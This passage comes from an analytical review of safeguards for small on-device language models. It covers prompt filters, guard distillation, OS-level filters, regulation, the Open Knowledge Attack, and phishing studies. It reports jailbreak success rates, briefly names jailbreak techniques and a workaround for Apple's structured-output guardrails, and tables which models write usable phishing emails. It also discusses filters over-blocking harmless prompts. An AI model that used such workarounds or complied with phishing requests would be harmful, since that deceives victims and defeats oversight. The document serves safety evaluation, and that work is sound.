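The unsafe rates come from the keyword judge that counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe. They therefore probably overstate the number of harmful answers prevented, even if the percentage is about right. Suppose a model fails to refuse 40 prompts and answers ten of them with gibberish. A filter that blocks 90% of prompts of every kind reduces the judge's count from 40 to 4, a fall of 36. The number of harmful answers also falls by 90%, but from 30 to 3, a fall of 27.

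The test sets were small, with 50 prompts from AdvBench and 120 from Behaviors. If a filter blocks 44 of 50 prompts, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 76% to 94%. Some test prompts also closely resembled prompts in Answerable-or-Not, the filter's own dataset. At least one Behaviors prompt was almost identical in meaning to a prompt there, with a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, and 124 pairs counted as highly similar. The researchers found little overlap on average, but an average over all possible pairs is bound to be low because most pairs concern different subjects.

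LiteLMGuard came second in a comparison with five guards that run on servers. It classified 94% of prompts correctly, about four percentage points behind Google's ShieldGemma, which is hundreds of times larger. But every prompt was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The comparison therefore did not measure how often LiteLMGuard wrongly blocks harmless prompts.

### When harmful prompts are rare

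The only evidence on how the filters handle harmless prompts comes from the Answerable-or-Not test, where half of the prompts were harmful. Harmful prompts are much rarer in ordinary use, so at the same error rates, a larger share of the prompts a filter flags would be harmless.

Nakka and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.92% and a false negative rate of 1.61%, but they don't say which class is positive. The filter is meant to recognise answerable prompts, which the dataset labels YES, so "answerable" is probably the positive class. A false positive would then be a harmful prompt that the filter lets through, and a false negative a harmless prompt that it blocks. This reverses the usual convention for filters, in which a positive is a prompt flagged as harmful.

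Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless.

harmful prompts missed = 100 × 0.0292 ≈ 3

harmless prompts blocked = 99,900 × 0.0161 ≈ 1,600

The filter stops 97 harmful prompts and about 1,600 harmless ones, so only about one block in 18 is correct.

| Per 100,000 prompts | "Answerable" is positive (likelier) | "Not answerable" is positive |
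|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts missed | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | about 1,600 | about 2,900 |
| Share of blocked prompts that are harmful | 5.7% | 3.3% |

Either way, someone who sends 20 prompts a day would be mistakenly blocked about every three days.

These estimates are rough. The published rates are consistent with a test of 488 prompts with 11 errors, four of which were blocked harmless prompts. With so few errors, the true rate of mistaken blocks could plausibly be from 0.6% to 4.1%, or about 600 to 4,100 prompts per 100,000. The harmless test prompts also came from harm categories, which made them harder to classify than ordinary prompts such as recipe requests, so the filter may make fewer mistakes in daily use. But it may also make more, because its training data included no such requests. A developer could easily measure the rate by running the filter on a few thousand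 ordinary prompts.

When the filter misses a harmful prompt, the chat model may still refuse to answer. This second safeguard helps less if both fail on the same prompts, such as harmful requests in mild language. A model like Phi-2 has had no refusal training, so safety depends almost entirely on the filter.

### Defences tested on 59 small models

Wang and colleagues tested four defences that act on the prompt with all 59 of their small models. They used direct requests and ten kinds of jailbreak, and averaged the results for each type of request across the models.

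| Defence | What it does | Effect on attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts with a very improbable stretch of text | Near zero for random-looking strings; none for direct requests |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe | Roughly halved for most methods |
| Retokenization | Splits words in unusual places before the model reads them | Down to about 20% for most methods |
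| Safety reminder | Tells the model, before and after the request, to answer responsibly | Reduced by 16% at most |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that plain harmful requests would not trigger it, because such requests are normal English. The filter is therefore no use against the users of most concern here, who type what they want and give up if they don't get it.

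Retokenization worked well against most attack methods, although some of the weaker models, including the StableLM family, still had attack success rates between 20% and 60%. It worked partly because it makes prompts harder to understand. One model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. It would presumably also misread a question about how to report identity theft.

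Llama Guard 3-1B is the most practical of the four for direct requests, although halving the rate is a modest reduction. If it also halved the rate for direct requests to TinyLlama, from 71% to about 36%, the result would still be above the 21% that Wang and colleagues measured for Llama-3.2-1B without any filter. Part of the shortfall may come from the questions about lobbying and government decisions, which may not match any of the guard's hazard categories. The guard did worst against one elaborate jailbreak, reducing its success by only 2%.

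The safety reminder needs no extra model and almost no memory, but it can only prompt a model to use refusals it has already learned. In the more robust families, attack success rates fell to between 54% and 86% of their original values. In the weaker families they hardly changed, and for MobileLLaMA they rose slightly. When asked directly, H2O-Danube2-1.8B produced some indication that it should answer safely, but still gave a harmful answer.

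The fifth defence, the extra training on jailbreaks described earlier, changes the model rather than running beside it. None of these tests measured how many harmless prompts each defence blocked or spoiled.

### Compressing a guard into a soft prompt

Alfarra and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm tried to keep the benefit of a guard without running one by using a soft prompt. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that don't correspond to real words. The app puts them in front of the user's prompt, where they influence the answer much as written instructions would. Training adjusts only these vectors, 100 in this case, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

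The training starts from 10,000 prompts, which need no labels. The chat model answers each prompt, and Llama Guard 3-1B reads the prompt and answer together and estimates the probability that they are safe. If it gives 90% for unsafe, the ideal combined system would show a fixed refusal 90% of the time and the original answer 10% of the time. The training program adjusts the soft prompt to make the chat model behave this way by itself. It maximises

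P(safe) × min(0, log [q(answer) ÷ P(safe)]) + P(unsafe) × min(0, log [q(refusal) ÷ P(unsafe)])

where q is the probability that the model with the soft prompt gives that text. In the example, the second part is negative until the probability of refusing reaches 0.9 and zero from then on, so training stops pushing once the model refuses often enough. For a prompt and answer that the guard considers safe, the first part pulls the model back towards its original answer.

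This method is derived from total variation distance, a measure that is 0 when two systems behave identically and 1 when they have no answers in common. The researchers prove that the average of any score between −1 and 1 can differ between the guarded system and its imitation by at most twice this distance. If the distance is 0.05, their rates of safe answers can't be more than ten percentage points apart. The proof doesn't guarantee the distance will stay small on prompts unlike those in training.

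#### Gains in safety and losses in usefulness

On HarmBench's harmful prompts, the one-billion-parameter Llama answered safely 71% of the time alone and 99% of the time with the guard. The soft prompt raised the safety scores of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B by 20%, while adding less than 10% to computation and less than 1% to memory use. Gains were smaller on a set of jailbreaks, at a little over 5%. Training on prompts from a general safety dataset worked better than training on prompts about hate speech.

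The 99% looks far better than the halving that Wang and colleagues found with the same guard, probably in part because the guard here checked the answer as well as the prompt. The scoring probably also raised the figure, because Alfarra and colleagues used Llama Guard 3-8B, a larger guard from the same family that is likely to miss some of the same unsafe answers. The soft prompt's gains have the same weakness, because one of these guards was used to train it and the other scored its answers.

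The researchers also ran the model on a phone with a recent Snapdragon chip to measure how useful it remained. The table shows scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | IFEval | GSM8K | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9 | 52.5 | |
| Soft prompt, total variation | 65.4 | 48.5 | Large |
| Soft prompt, KL divergence | 67.7 | 45.1 | Large |
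| Soft prompt rewarded only for safety scores | 70.7 | 54.9 | Marginal |

KL divergence is another measure of how far two systems differ. Alfarra and colleagues call the losses minimal, but the drop of four to seven points in mathematics is about the same as, or larger than, the drop in Llama-3.2-3B after plain refusal training. As with that training, neither test shows whether the model has begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

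A soft prompt still looks like a good choice for a company that ships one model on millions of phones. It is less convenient for an app that lets users choose their own model, because each model needs its own soft prompt, whereas LiteLMGuard works with all of them. Someone who controls the app can easily leave out either one, as with any outer filter.

### SAFESHIELD: several checks in a row

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) takes the opposite approach and surrounds a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with four stages of checks. The first screens the prompt with lists of harmless and harmful patterns and a small classifier that detects manipulation attempts. The second identifies what the user wants and can add instructions for the model. The third looks up relevant documents. The fourth checks the answer for harmful content and signs that the model made something up, partly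 by generating several more answers and seeing whether they agree.

The second stage could help a person in distress more than a simple filter would. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a request suggests a risk of self-harm. The system can flag the risk to the chat model and let it respond, whereas a prompt filter would only block the message. But they tested this stage on banking questions, so there is no evidence yet of how often it would detect distress.

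On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD blocked more of both kinds than the model did alone.

| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 69.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-4B with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 89.5% |

Overall accuracy rose from 83.75% to 88.75%, but that figure gives equal weight to harmful and harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, then in every 100,000 prompts SAFESHIELD would stop 19 more harmful ones than the model alone and block about 9,000 more harmless ones. That is more than 470 extra harmless prompts blocked for each extra harmful prompt stopped. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test was small. A ratio like this might be acceptable in an app for children, but in few general assistants.

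Results on HarmBench were much better. With both checks, one of 400 harmful prompts (0.25%) led to an unsafe answer, compared with 15.75% for the model alone. Removing the prompt check raised the rate to 6.75%, while removing the answer check made no difference. For blunt requests, then, the prompt check alone provided nearly all the benefit, and it needs less computation. The answer check may matter more for mistakes and invented facts, which HarmBench doesn't test.

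SAFESHIELD responded faster than the unprotected model on these prompts, averaging 0.3 seconds instead of 2.5, because it blocked most of them before the model wrote anything. Harmless prompts would not get this speedup, because they have to go through every stage. Without the prompt check, more prompts reached the later stages and the average rose to 4 seconds. Zhou and colleagues do not report a test on a phone, where generating several answers to check one would also drain the battery.

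### Handing the conversation to the cloud

A device can also leave the difficult part to a cloud model. Cheng and colleagues designed a system like this for watches and smart glasses, mainly to make assistants seem faster. A model with 28 million parameters writes the first four to eight words on the device, and a cloud model continues the sentence. On the Orange Pi, the first four words took 55 milliseconds, so the user has something to read while the cloud model responds.

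The researchers also sent the pair 80 prompts that a model should not answer directly. The small model openly refused 31 of them. It sometimes began giving unsafe instructions, and the cloud model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had to change direction mid-sentence. The cloud model steered 33 of the other 49 responses to harmless answers. If the 31 refusals also held to the end, 64 of the 80 prompts (80%) ended safely.

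It is surprising that a model this small refuses at all, and the cloud model clearly helped. But the design may also make the cloud model's task harder. The cloud model is told to continue the opening smoothly, and Kaya's experiments with quantized models showed that a compliant opening can lead a model to give harmful answers it would otherwise rarely give. Cheng and colleagues did not report how the cloud model handled the same 80 prompts alone, so either the openings or the cloud model itself could have caused the 16 failures.

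Handing prompts to a larger model off the device also gives up much of the reason for using an on-device model. It needs a connection, and Cheng and colleagues warn that sensitive questions, such as those about health, leave the device. A developer could limit this by sending only the prompts that a local filter flags. At LiteLMGuard's published error rates, that would be about 1,700 of 100,000 prompts, most of them harmless, and the larger model could answer them properly when the filter would otherwise have blocked them. But the flagged prompts would include many that people most want to keep private. Someone who chose an offline model to talk about suicide might stop using it after learning that it sent those messages elsewhere.

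## Safeguards supplied by operating systems, app makers, model hosts and the law

Apple, Google and Microsoft run separate safety filters alongside the main models built into their operating systems, but they publish little about how well the filters work. A chat app that loads downloaded weights has no such filter unless its developer adds one, and model hosts don't seem to test whether compressed copies of a model still refuse harmful requests. The best-known AI safety laws mostly concern models trained with hundreds of times more computation than small on-device models.

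### What the built-in filters check

Android apps reach Gemini Nano through AICore, a system service that runs the model. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three layers of protection. First, the model is trained for safety. Second, when Google adapts the model to a particular app by training a small set of added weights, Google includes safety examples suited to that app. Third, AICore runs both the prompt and the answer through safety filters before the app receives the answer.

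Windows includes Phi Silica, a small Microsoft model, and checks both the prompts it receives and the answers it gives. Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* lists the same four categories of harmful content as the company's Azure cloud service, so the filter covers self-harm but not fraud.

Kery and Chu of Apple explained the company's system to app developers in a 2025 talk, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*. According to WWDC Notes' summary, Apple's framework screens the developer's instructions, the user's prompts and the model's calls to other software. It then filters the model's answers in case something harmful got past the first check.

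Whether browsers filter their built-in models is less clear. Google describes its Android filters as part of AICore, which desktop Chrome doesn't use, so that description isn't evidence that Chrome has a filter. Microsoft's *Prompt API* guide explains how websites can send prompts to Phi-4-mini, which is built into Edge. The guide warns that the model's output may be unreliable or offensive but describes no content filter. It also links to a playground page where anyone with a preview version of Edge can type prompts and choose the system prompt.

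If Edge has no filter, it relies entirely on Phi-4-mini to refuse harmful requests. The model's refusals were among the best that Wang and colleagues measured, but Edge may not be running the version they tested. Phi-4-mini's 3.8 billion weights take 7.6 GB at 16 bits each, and Edge requires only 5.5 GB of graphics memory, so it probably runs a compressed copy, whose refusals may differ from the original's. In June 2026, Microsoft also released a preview of a newer model for Edge, Aion-1.0-Instruct, for which no refusal rates seem to be public (Microsoft, 2026).

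### What happens when a filter blocks something

On Android, the app receives an error instead of an answer when a policy check blocks a response. Google's *GenAiException.ErrorCode* includes one code for a request that fails a policy check, one for an answer that fails, and one for a request that the model can't answer because of such a check. The third error can arrive while the answer is appearing on the screen, and Google suggests removing the whole text if that happens.

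None of the three codes identifies the type of harm. A developer who wants an app to show a crisis line after blocking a message about suicide, but not after blocking an insult, has to find another way to tell them apart. If the app only displayed "something went wrong", a person in distress would get less help than a well-trained model might have given.

Apple's framework also returns an error, and developers have complained that it appears for harmless text. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a blocked request about the snooker player Judd Trump. In *FoundationModels GenerationError error 2 on iOS 26 beta 3*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer reports a block on a sentence about the television comedy *Murderbot*. Ziqiao Chen of Apple advises developers to remove words that might seem sensitive, add detail to short prompts, and report the block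 if the text is harmless.

Such filters can also be inconsistent. A reply in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* notes that Apple's guardrails vary with the user's language and region. Another developer in that thread found that identical requests to analyse a song sometimes passed and sometimes failed on iOS 27, though on Apple's servers, not on the device. People post on such forums when something breaks, so the complaints can't show how common false blocks are. They do suggest that the filters react to individual words, a weakness they share with the research filters described earlier.

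### What developers can relax

Google gives Android developers no setting for the safety filters. The options listed in its *Get started with Prompt API* control things like randomness and the number of answers. The API doesn't work on phones with an unlocked bootloader, and unlocking the bootloader is usually the first step in replacing the system software. Google advises against using the API for answers longer than 256 tokens, but a phishing email fits within that. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, AICore limits how often each app can call the model and works only while the app is on the screen. Google probably introduced these limits to save battery, but they also hinder bulk misuse, such as producing thousands of phishing emails.

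On Windows, developers can set the filter's strictness separately for each category of content, and separately for prompts and answers. Microsoft's *Content moderation* lists "medium" as the default and "low" as a stricter level that allows only the mildest content. It lists the most permissive level, "high", as unavailable because Windows always blocks the most severe content. Developers should therefore only be able to make the filter stricter than the default. But the page's sample code sets sexual content to "high", and Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* tells developers to "always enable" moderation, which suggests they may be able to turn it off. A test with a few dozen prompts would show which description is correct.

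Windows developers can also change Phi Silica's behavior by loading their own added weights. Earlier experiments showed that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Microsoft's filter would presumably still check the text, but it would not make up for the loss if the model stopped refusing requests for help with fraud.

Apple offers a more permissive setting for apps that have to process sensitive text, for example to summarize a violent news story. It works only when the model returns plain text. If the app asks for structured data, such as a form with named fields, the normal guardrails apply, which is why the snooker developer's request failed even with the setting on. *Safety and Best Practices*, a guide by an independent developer, describes a workaround in which the app asks for plain text laid out as structured data.

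| Built-in model | What the documented filter checks | What a developer can relax |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano on Android | Prompts and answers | No setting offered |
| Phi Silica on Windows | Prompts and answers, in four categories | Unclear; the most severe content stays blocked |
| Apple's on-device model | Instructions, prompts, calls to other software, answers | Some checks, for plain text only |
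| Phi-4-mini in Edge | No filter described | Not applicable |

### What the terms forbid

The companies also restrict what developers may do. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which cover Gemini Nano on Android, forbid bypassing the safety features, extracting the weights and breaking Google's policy on prohibited uses. The terms also bar developers from offering medical advice or building apps that people under 18 are likely to use. For Chrome, Google's *The Prompt API* requires developers to acknowledge a similar policy before using the model.

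These terms give Google grounds to act against an app's developer, but they do little to stop users from misusing the app. According to Google's developer guide to Gemini Nano, AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers, so Google has no log to check for misuse. Google also states that developers are "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps.

Strict terms may lead developers to use the least protected models for some of the most sensitive purposes. A developer building something like MindGap, the proposed assistant for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, would struggle to use Gemini Nano without breaking the rule on medical advice. The obvious alternative is a downloaded model, which comes with no filter.

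### How well the built-in safeguards work

There is hardly any public evidence of how well these safeguards work. Microsoft says it checks how Phi Silica responds to harmful themes and whether the filter settings behave as expected, but it has released no evaluation figures. It also says the filters reduce the risk of jailbreaks but don't eliminate it. Zhang and Couque write that Google's filters work "without any loss in quality", but they give no numbers for this or for how much harmful content the filters catch. In a comparison Apple published in 2024, human graders found fewer harmful answers from its on-device model than from several open models, but Apple has since replaced that model.

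No independent study seems to have measured how often any of these systems, with its filters on, answers direct harmful requests. An outside researcher could do this with an ordinary phone, a small app and one of the public prompt sets. Android's error codes would help because they distinguish a blocked prompt from a blocked answer. The study would also need to include harmless requests, given the complaints about Apple's guardrails.

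Built-in models can be updated automatically, an advantage that doesn't depend on the quality of their filters. According to Google's guide, AICore keeps the model up to date, so a repaired version can reach phones without any effort from their owners.

### Chat apps that load downloaded weights

A chat app that includes its own model doesn't use any of these system services, and many such apps let users load any compatible model file. Microsoft advises developers who use local models to choose a suitable model, test it and add content filters, but Windows will run an app whose developer ignores this advice.

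Google Play's policy on AI-generated content covers chatbot apps. It makes developers responsible for preventing prohibited content, such as child sexual abuse material and content that enables deception, and requires them to let users report offensive answers without leaving the app. The policy concerns what the app generates, so it still applies when the model runs locally. But reporting depends on the user objecting to the answer. A phisher won't report an email they can use, and a person in distress may not report a harmful answer either.

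Apple's App Store has relied more on general rules against objectionable and dangerous content, and on age ratings for which developers must consider what a chatbot might produce. Neither store is known to require a minimum refusal rate. A reviewer who tries a few prompts might notice a model as compliant as TinyLlama, but would easily miss one that fails to refuse one harmful request in ten. Laptop users can also avoid app stores by installing a chat program from its maker's website.

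Model hosts check uploaded files for security risks. Hugging Face, for example, scans for malware, file formats that can run hidden code, and passwords left in by mistake. These scans protect the computer that opens the file, but they don't test whether the model will write a phishing email, and Hugging Face is not known to test this before it publishes a quantized copy. It also hosts models whose makers have deliberately removed the refusals and advertise this.

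### Testing the copy that people run

Nakka and colleagues recommend that companies that ship small models run safety tests on the quantized version and not only on the 16-bit original. They also recommend that hosts such as Hugging Face require automated safety checks before publishing quantized copies from the community. Because the models in the phone experiment leaked personal information, they advise app developers to filter the model's output and keep passwords and other secrets out of its prompts.

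The first recommendation is sound because some 4-bit copies in other tests lost most of their refusals, although the phone experiment didn't isolate the effect of quantization. Microsoft comes closest to following the recommendation, since it reviews the safety behaviour of Phi Silica, which is already the version optimised for Windows. Without published results, outsiders can't tell how thorough that review is.

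Apple, Google and Microsoft already filter the output of the models built into their operating systems. They did not add these filters in response to the work of Nakka and colleagues, and the filters don't cover apps that use their own models.

No major host appears to have adopted the second recommendation, although it would be cheap. Suppose a host sent 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests to each new copy and compared the answers with stored answers from the original. At 128 tokens per answer, the copy would have to write about 77,000 tokens, which takes a graphics card a few minutes. Kaya found that the label on up to a tenth of answers can change even when nothing important has happened to the model. With that much instability, the standard error of the change in harmful answers is

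√(0.10 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The host could therefore detect a shift of about four points or more. It would not reliably detect smaller losses, but it would easily detect the two copies of Llama-3.2-1B whose refusal rates fell by more than 60 points in Kadadekar's audit.

It is harder to decide what the host should do with a copy that fails. If the host blocked it, the uploader could publish it elsewhere, and the host would have to explain why it accepts other models that don't refuse requests as long as their makers say so openly. Showing the result beside the download button seems more workable. It would warn developers who want a safe model and don't know that this copy is less safe than the original, though it might also help people looking for a model that doesn't refuse.

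### Which laws reach small models

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold: a model that generates text is likely to count if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

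Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to adjust the weights. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² = 5.4 × 10²² operations, just over half the threshold. With 3 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is about 1.6 × 10²³, which is above the threshold. The table applies this calculation to models from earlier sections, using their makers' token counts, and lists the rates that Wang and colleagues measured for direct requests.

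| Model | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²³? | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLaMA-1.4B | 1.3 trillion | 1.1 × 10²² | No | 77.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 trillion | 2.0 × 10²² | No | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² | No | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | Yes | 27.1% |

The two models that refuse least are far below the threshold, so a rule based on computation can miss the models with the weakest refusals.

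The rule of thumb also leaves out computation by other models used in training. Meta made its two small Llama models by cutting down a larger one, and trained them partly on the outputs of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. If the 70-billion-parameter model processed all 9 trillion tokens, that alone took 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² = 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than ten times the threshold. A small model trained this way could therefore be covered or not depending on whether a regulator counts the larger models' computation.

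The EU AI Act requires the maker of a covered model to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires the model to refuse any request. Only makers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about 60 times the total for Llama-3.2-3B.

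Makers of open-source models have even lighter duties. The Act waives the technical documentation and the information for other companies if the maker publishes the weights free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The maker still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. A licence that restricts commercial use or the number of users doesn't qualify.

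The person who uploads a quantized copy almost certainly has no duties under these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama-3.2-3B, a third is about 5 × 10²² floating-point operations. Quantization can remove most of a model's refusals, but running a million tokens of calibration text through the model takes only about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, millions of times less than the threshold.

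#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 600 times the estimated training compute of Llama-3.2-3B. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and the same revenue threshold. Google and Meta easily exceed that threshold, but that doesn't make their small models frontier models. Both laws are meant to address catastrophes caused by the most capable systems, not phishing emails written by a phone model.

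#### Companion chatbots and product liability

Laws on companion chatbots are more relevant because they depend on what a product does, not how much computation went into it. California's SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a platform with chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York has a similar law for anyone who "operates or provides" an AI companion.

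Neither definition depends on where the model runs, so a company that sells an offline companion app in these states is probably covered. It could meet the main duty with a small classifier on the phone that displays a crisis line. California's reporting rule would be harder to meet. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, and a company can't get that number from an app that never contacts it. Sending only a count, with no conversation text, would be enough, but the company could then no longer promise that nothing leaves the device.

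Laws on companion chatbots are hard to apply when no company offers the companion. Someone can load a general model into a general chat program and write a system prompt telling it to act as a devoted friend. That user may be the kind of isolated person the laws are meant to protect, but the maker of the weights doesn't operate a platform, and the maker of the program may never have intended this use. Courts have yet to settle whether either counts as an operator.

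The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injuries caused by a defect, including medically recognised psychological harm. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. But a company that builds a free model into a commercial app can be liable for harm caused by the model's defects, which gives it a reason to test the model even where no safety law requires it to.

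### Should small open models have lighter or heavier duties?

Supporters of light legal duties on model makers can point out that many small models come from universities, hobbyists and start-ups that couldn't afford a compliance department. Researchers also need models without safety training, such as Phi-2. Duties on makers do little to stop a determined person, who can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. If a small model adds little to what a search engine already provides, its marginal risk is low, and the law might do more good by pursuing people who use models for phishing.

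The first argument for heavier duties is that basic safeguards are inexpensive. Bianchi and colleagues reduced harmful answers with few safety examples and little computing, so a company that can pretrain a model has little reason to call such work too expensive. Safeguards also stop people who give up at the first refusal, even if determined attackers can get around them. Voluntary action has put filters in the major operating systems, but it has produced almost no published results, and no hosts are known to check quantized copies.

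Much of this disagreement would disappear if the duty fell on whoever releases a finished product to the public, rather than on everyone who publishes weights. A company that ships a chat app chooses the model, the compressed copy and the filter, and can test them together. Requiring it to publish how often that combination answers harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones would be a small burden, and researchers could still share unfinished models freely. The requirement would not cover people who download a bare model and run it in their own program. For that case, lawmakers would have to decide whether the harm is serious enough to justify duties on the model's maker.

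## What plain answers make possible in phishing and self-harm

A small model that doesn't refuse can write a scam message without anyone but its user knowing. It probably adds little to what a phisher can already do, because larger open models and some cloud chatbots also write such messages when asked. The risk of self-harm is harder to judge, because a bad answer can hurt the person who asked for it even if it is poorly written, and most of the available evidence comes from cloud chatbots or from models far too large for a phone.

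### The Open Knowledge Attack

The scenario described earlier comes from Nakka and colleagues, who call it the Open Knowledge Attack. Someone quantizes an open model, which weakens its safeguards. A casual user then downloads the model, finds that it rarely refuses, gradually turns malicious, and acts on its answers.

To demonstrate the attack, the researchers put plainly worded requests to Phi-2 and RedPajama-3B, which they chose because both had readily given harmful answers in their earlier tests. Both models answered requests of six types:

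| Type of request | What the models supplied |
|---|---|
| Societal harm | Instructions for making improvised weapons |
| Illegal activities | Plans for burglary and credit card fraud |
| Hate | A hateful post about Jews and vulgar comments about a girl's photo |
| Phishing | Emails asking for money through Bitcoin or PayPal |
| Self-harm | Answers that could endanger the person asking |
| Disinformation | False claims written to mislead readers |

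Other researchers had needed elaborate jailbreaks to get larger models to answer some of these requests, such as leading up to the question over several turns or hiding the key word in ASCII art. Phi-2 and RedPajama answered them when asked directly. This difference mainly shows how much refusal training achieves, since the makers of these two models describe no such training.

Because Phi-2 lacks refusal training, a user could also have gotten harmful answers from Microsoft's original model without downloading the tampered, quantized copy. Before quantization, Phi-2 gave harmful answers to 230 of 939 prompts.

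Nakka and colleagues describe the answers as valid and accurate, but these are selected examples, and a screenshot of a fluent plan can't show that the plan would work. They also acknowledge that each model's abilities limit the danger it poses.

The researchers observed no users, so the user's change of heart remains an assumption. They rate the attack's severity as very high partly because 346 million people use AI tools and 4.88 billion use smartphones. Most of those people will never load an open model into a chat app, and most who do will not go on to commit a crime. The more realistic concern is someone who already wants to send a scam or is already thinking about suicide.

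### Where a model helps in a phishing campaign

A phisher has to choose targets, write messages, deliver them and collect the money or passwords. A small offline model helps most with the writing.

| Step | What a small offline model can do | What the phisher still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Pick out facts about a person from text | A list of addresses and a way to search the web |
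| Writing | Draft, translate and reword messages | Some judgement about what will convince |
| Sending | Almost nothing | Mail servers, domains and a way past spam filters |
| Collecting | Draft the wording of a fake page or a reply | A working website and a way to move money |

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, automated the first two steps with models running on their own hardware. They assumed an attacker who avoids cloud services for secrecy. A program searched the web for each target's email address, and Llama-3.2-3B extracted any information about the target from the resulting pages. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter reasoning model turned the extracts into a profile. Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, picked a plausible sender and wrote the email.

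Llama-3.2-3B, the only small model in the final system, extracted facts about a named person from web pages and never had to write anything deceptive. Refusal training would rarely prevent this, because such extraction is ordinary office work. In preliminary tests, smaller open models often struggled to write well-structured emails that suited the recipient. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Phi-4 on invented profiles and matching phishing emails that GPT-4o had written, so building this offline system still required a cloud model.

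Collecting passwords takes a convincing website, and models have been less help with that. Çetin, Birinci and colleagues asked six models for phishing pages in *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*. When a model complied with a direct request, the researchers rated the page nearly ready to use 48% of the time. The share was 84% for GPT-4o's developer interface, but 27% and 31% for the two models they classed as local, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Server code appeared in 10% of the answers, though the prompts hadn't specifically asked for it, so a beginner would still have had work to do.

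### Which models write phishing emails on request

Çetin and colleagues at Sabancı University and the University of Kent ran their tests in August 2024. They sent each model seven direct prompts and six elaborate ones, repeating each prompt ten times. The elaborate prompts hid their purpose behind a cover story, such as a staff survey or a security test.

| Model | Direct requests for phishing emails answered | Elaborate requests answered |
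|---|---|---|
| Gemini, developer interface | 14% | 97% |
| Gemini, website | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, developer interface | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, website | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 87% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 100% |

The two local models complied most often with direct requests, but GPT-4o complied nearly as often. These figures are imprecise because nearly every count of direct answers is a multiple of ten, which suggests that a model usually responded the same way to a prompt all ten times. Gemini's 14% is ten answers out of 70, and may reflect a single prompt. Some of the direct prompts also included a claim that the request was for training or research, so they weren't all as blunt as the requests in the Open Knowledge Attack.

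Çetin and colleagues scored the emails for a link, urgent wording, fear of loss and a generic greeting. None of these features shows that a reader would believe the email, and a generic greeting is a well-known sign of a scam. The study is therefore poor evidence about whether the emails would deceive anyone, though it is good evidence about the models' compliance in 2024.

*GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) tested eight open models offline, using 200 prompts each for emails, text messages, voice calls and websites. It counted the answers an attacker could use without changes.

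| Model | Parameters | Usable phishing emails | Usable text messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | 26.5% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 45.5% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 59.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 85.5% | 44.5% |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 89% | 82% |
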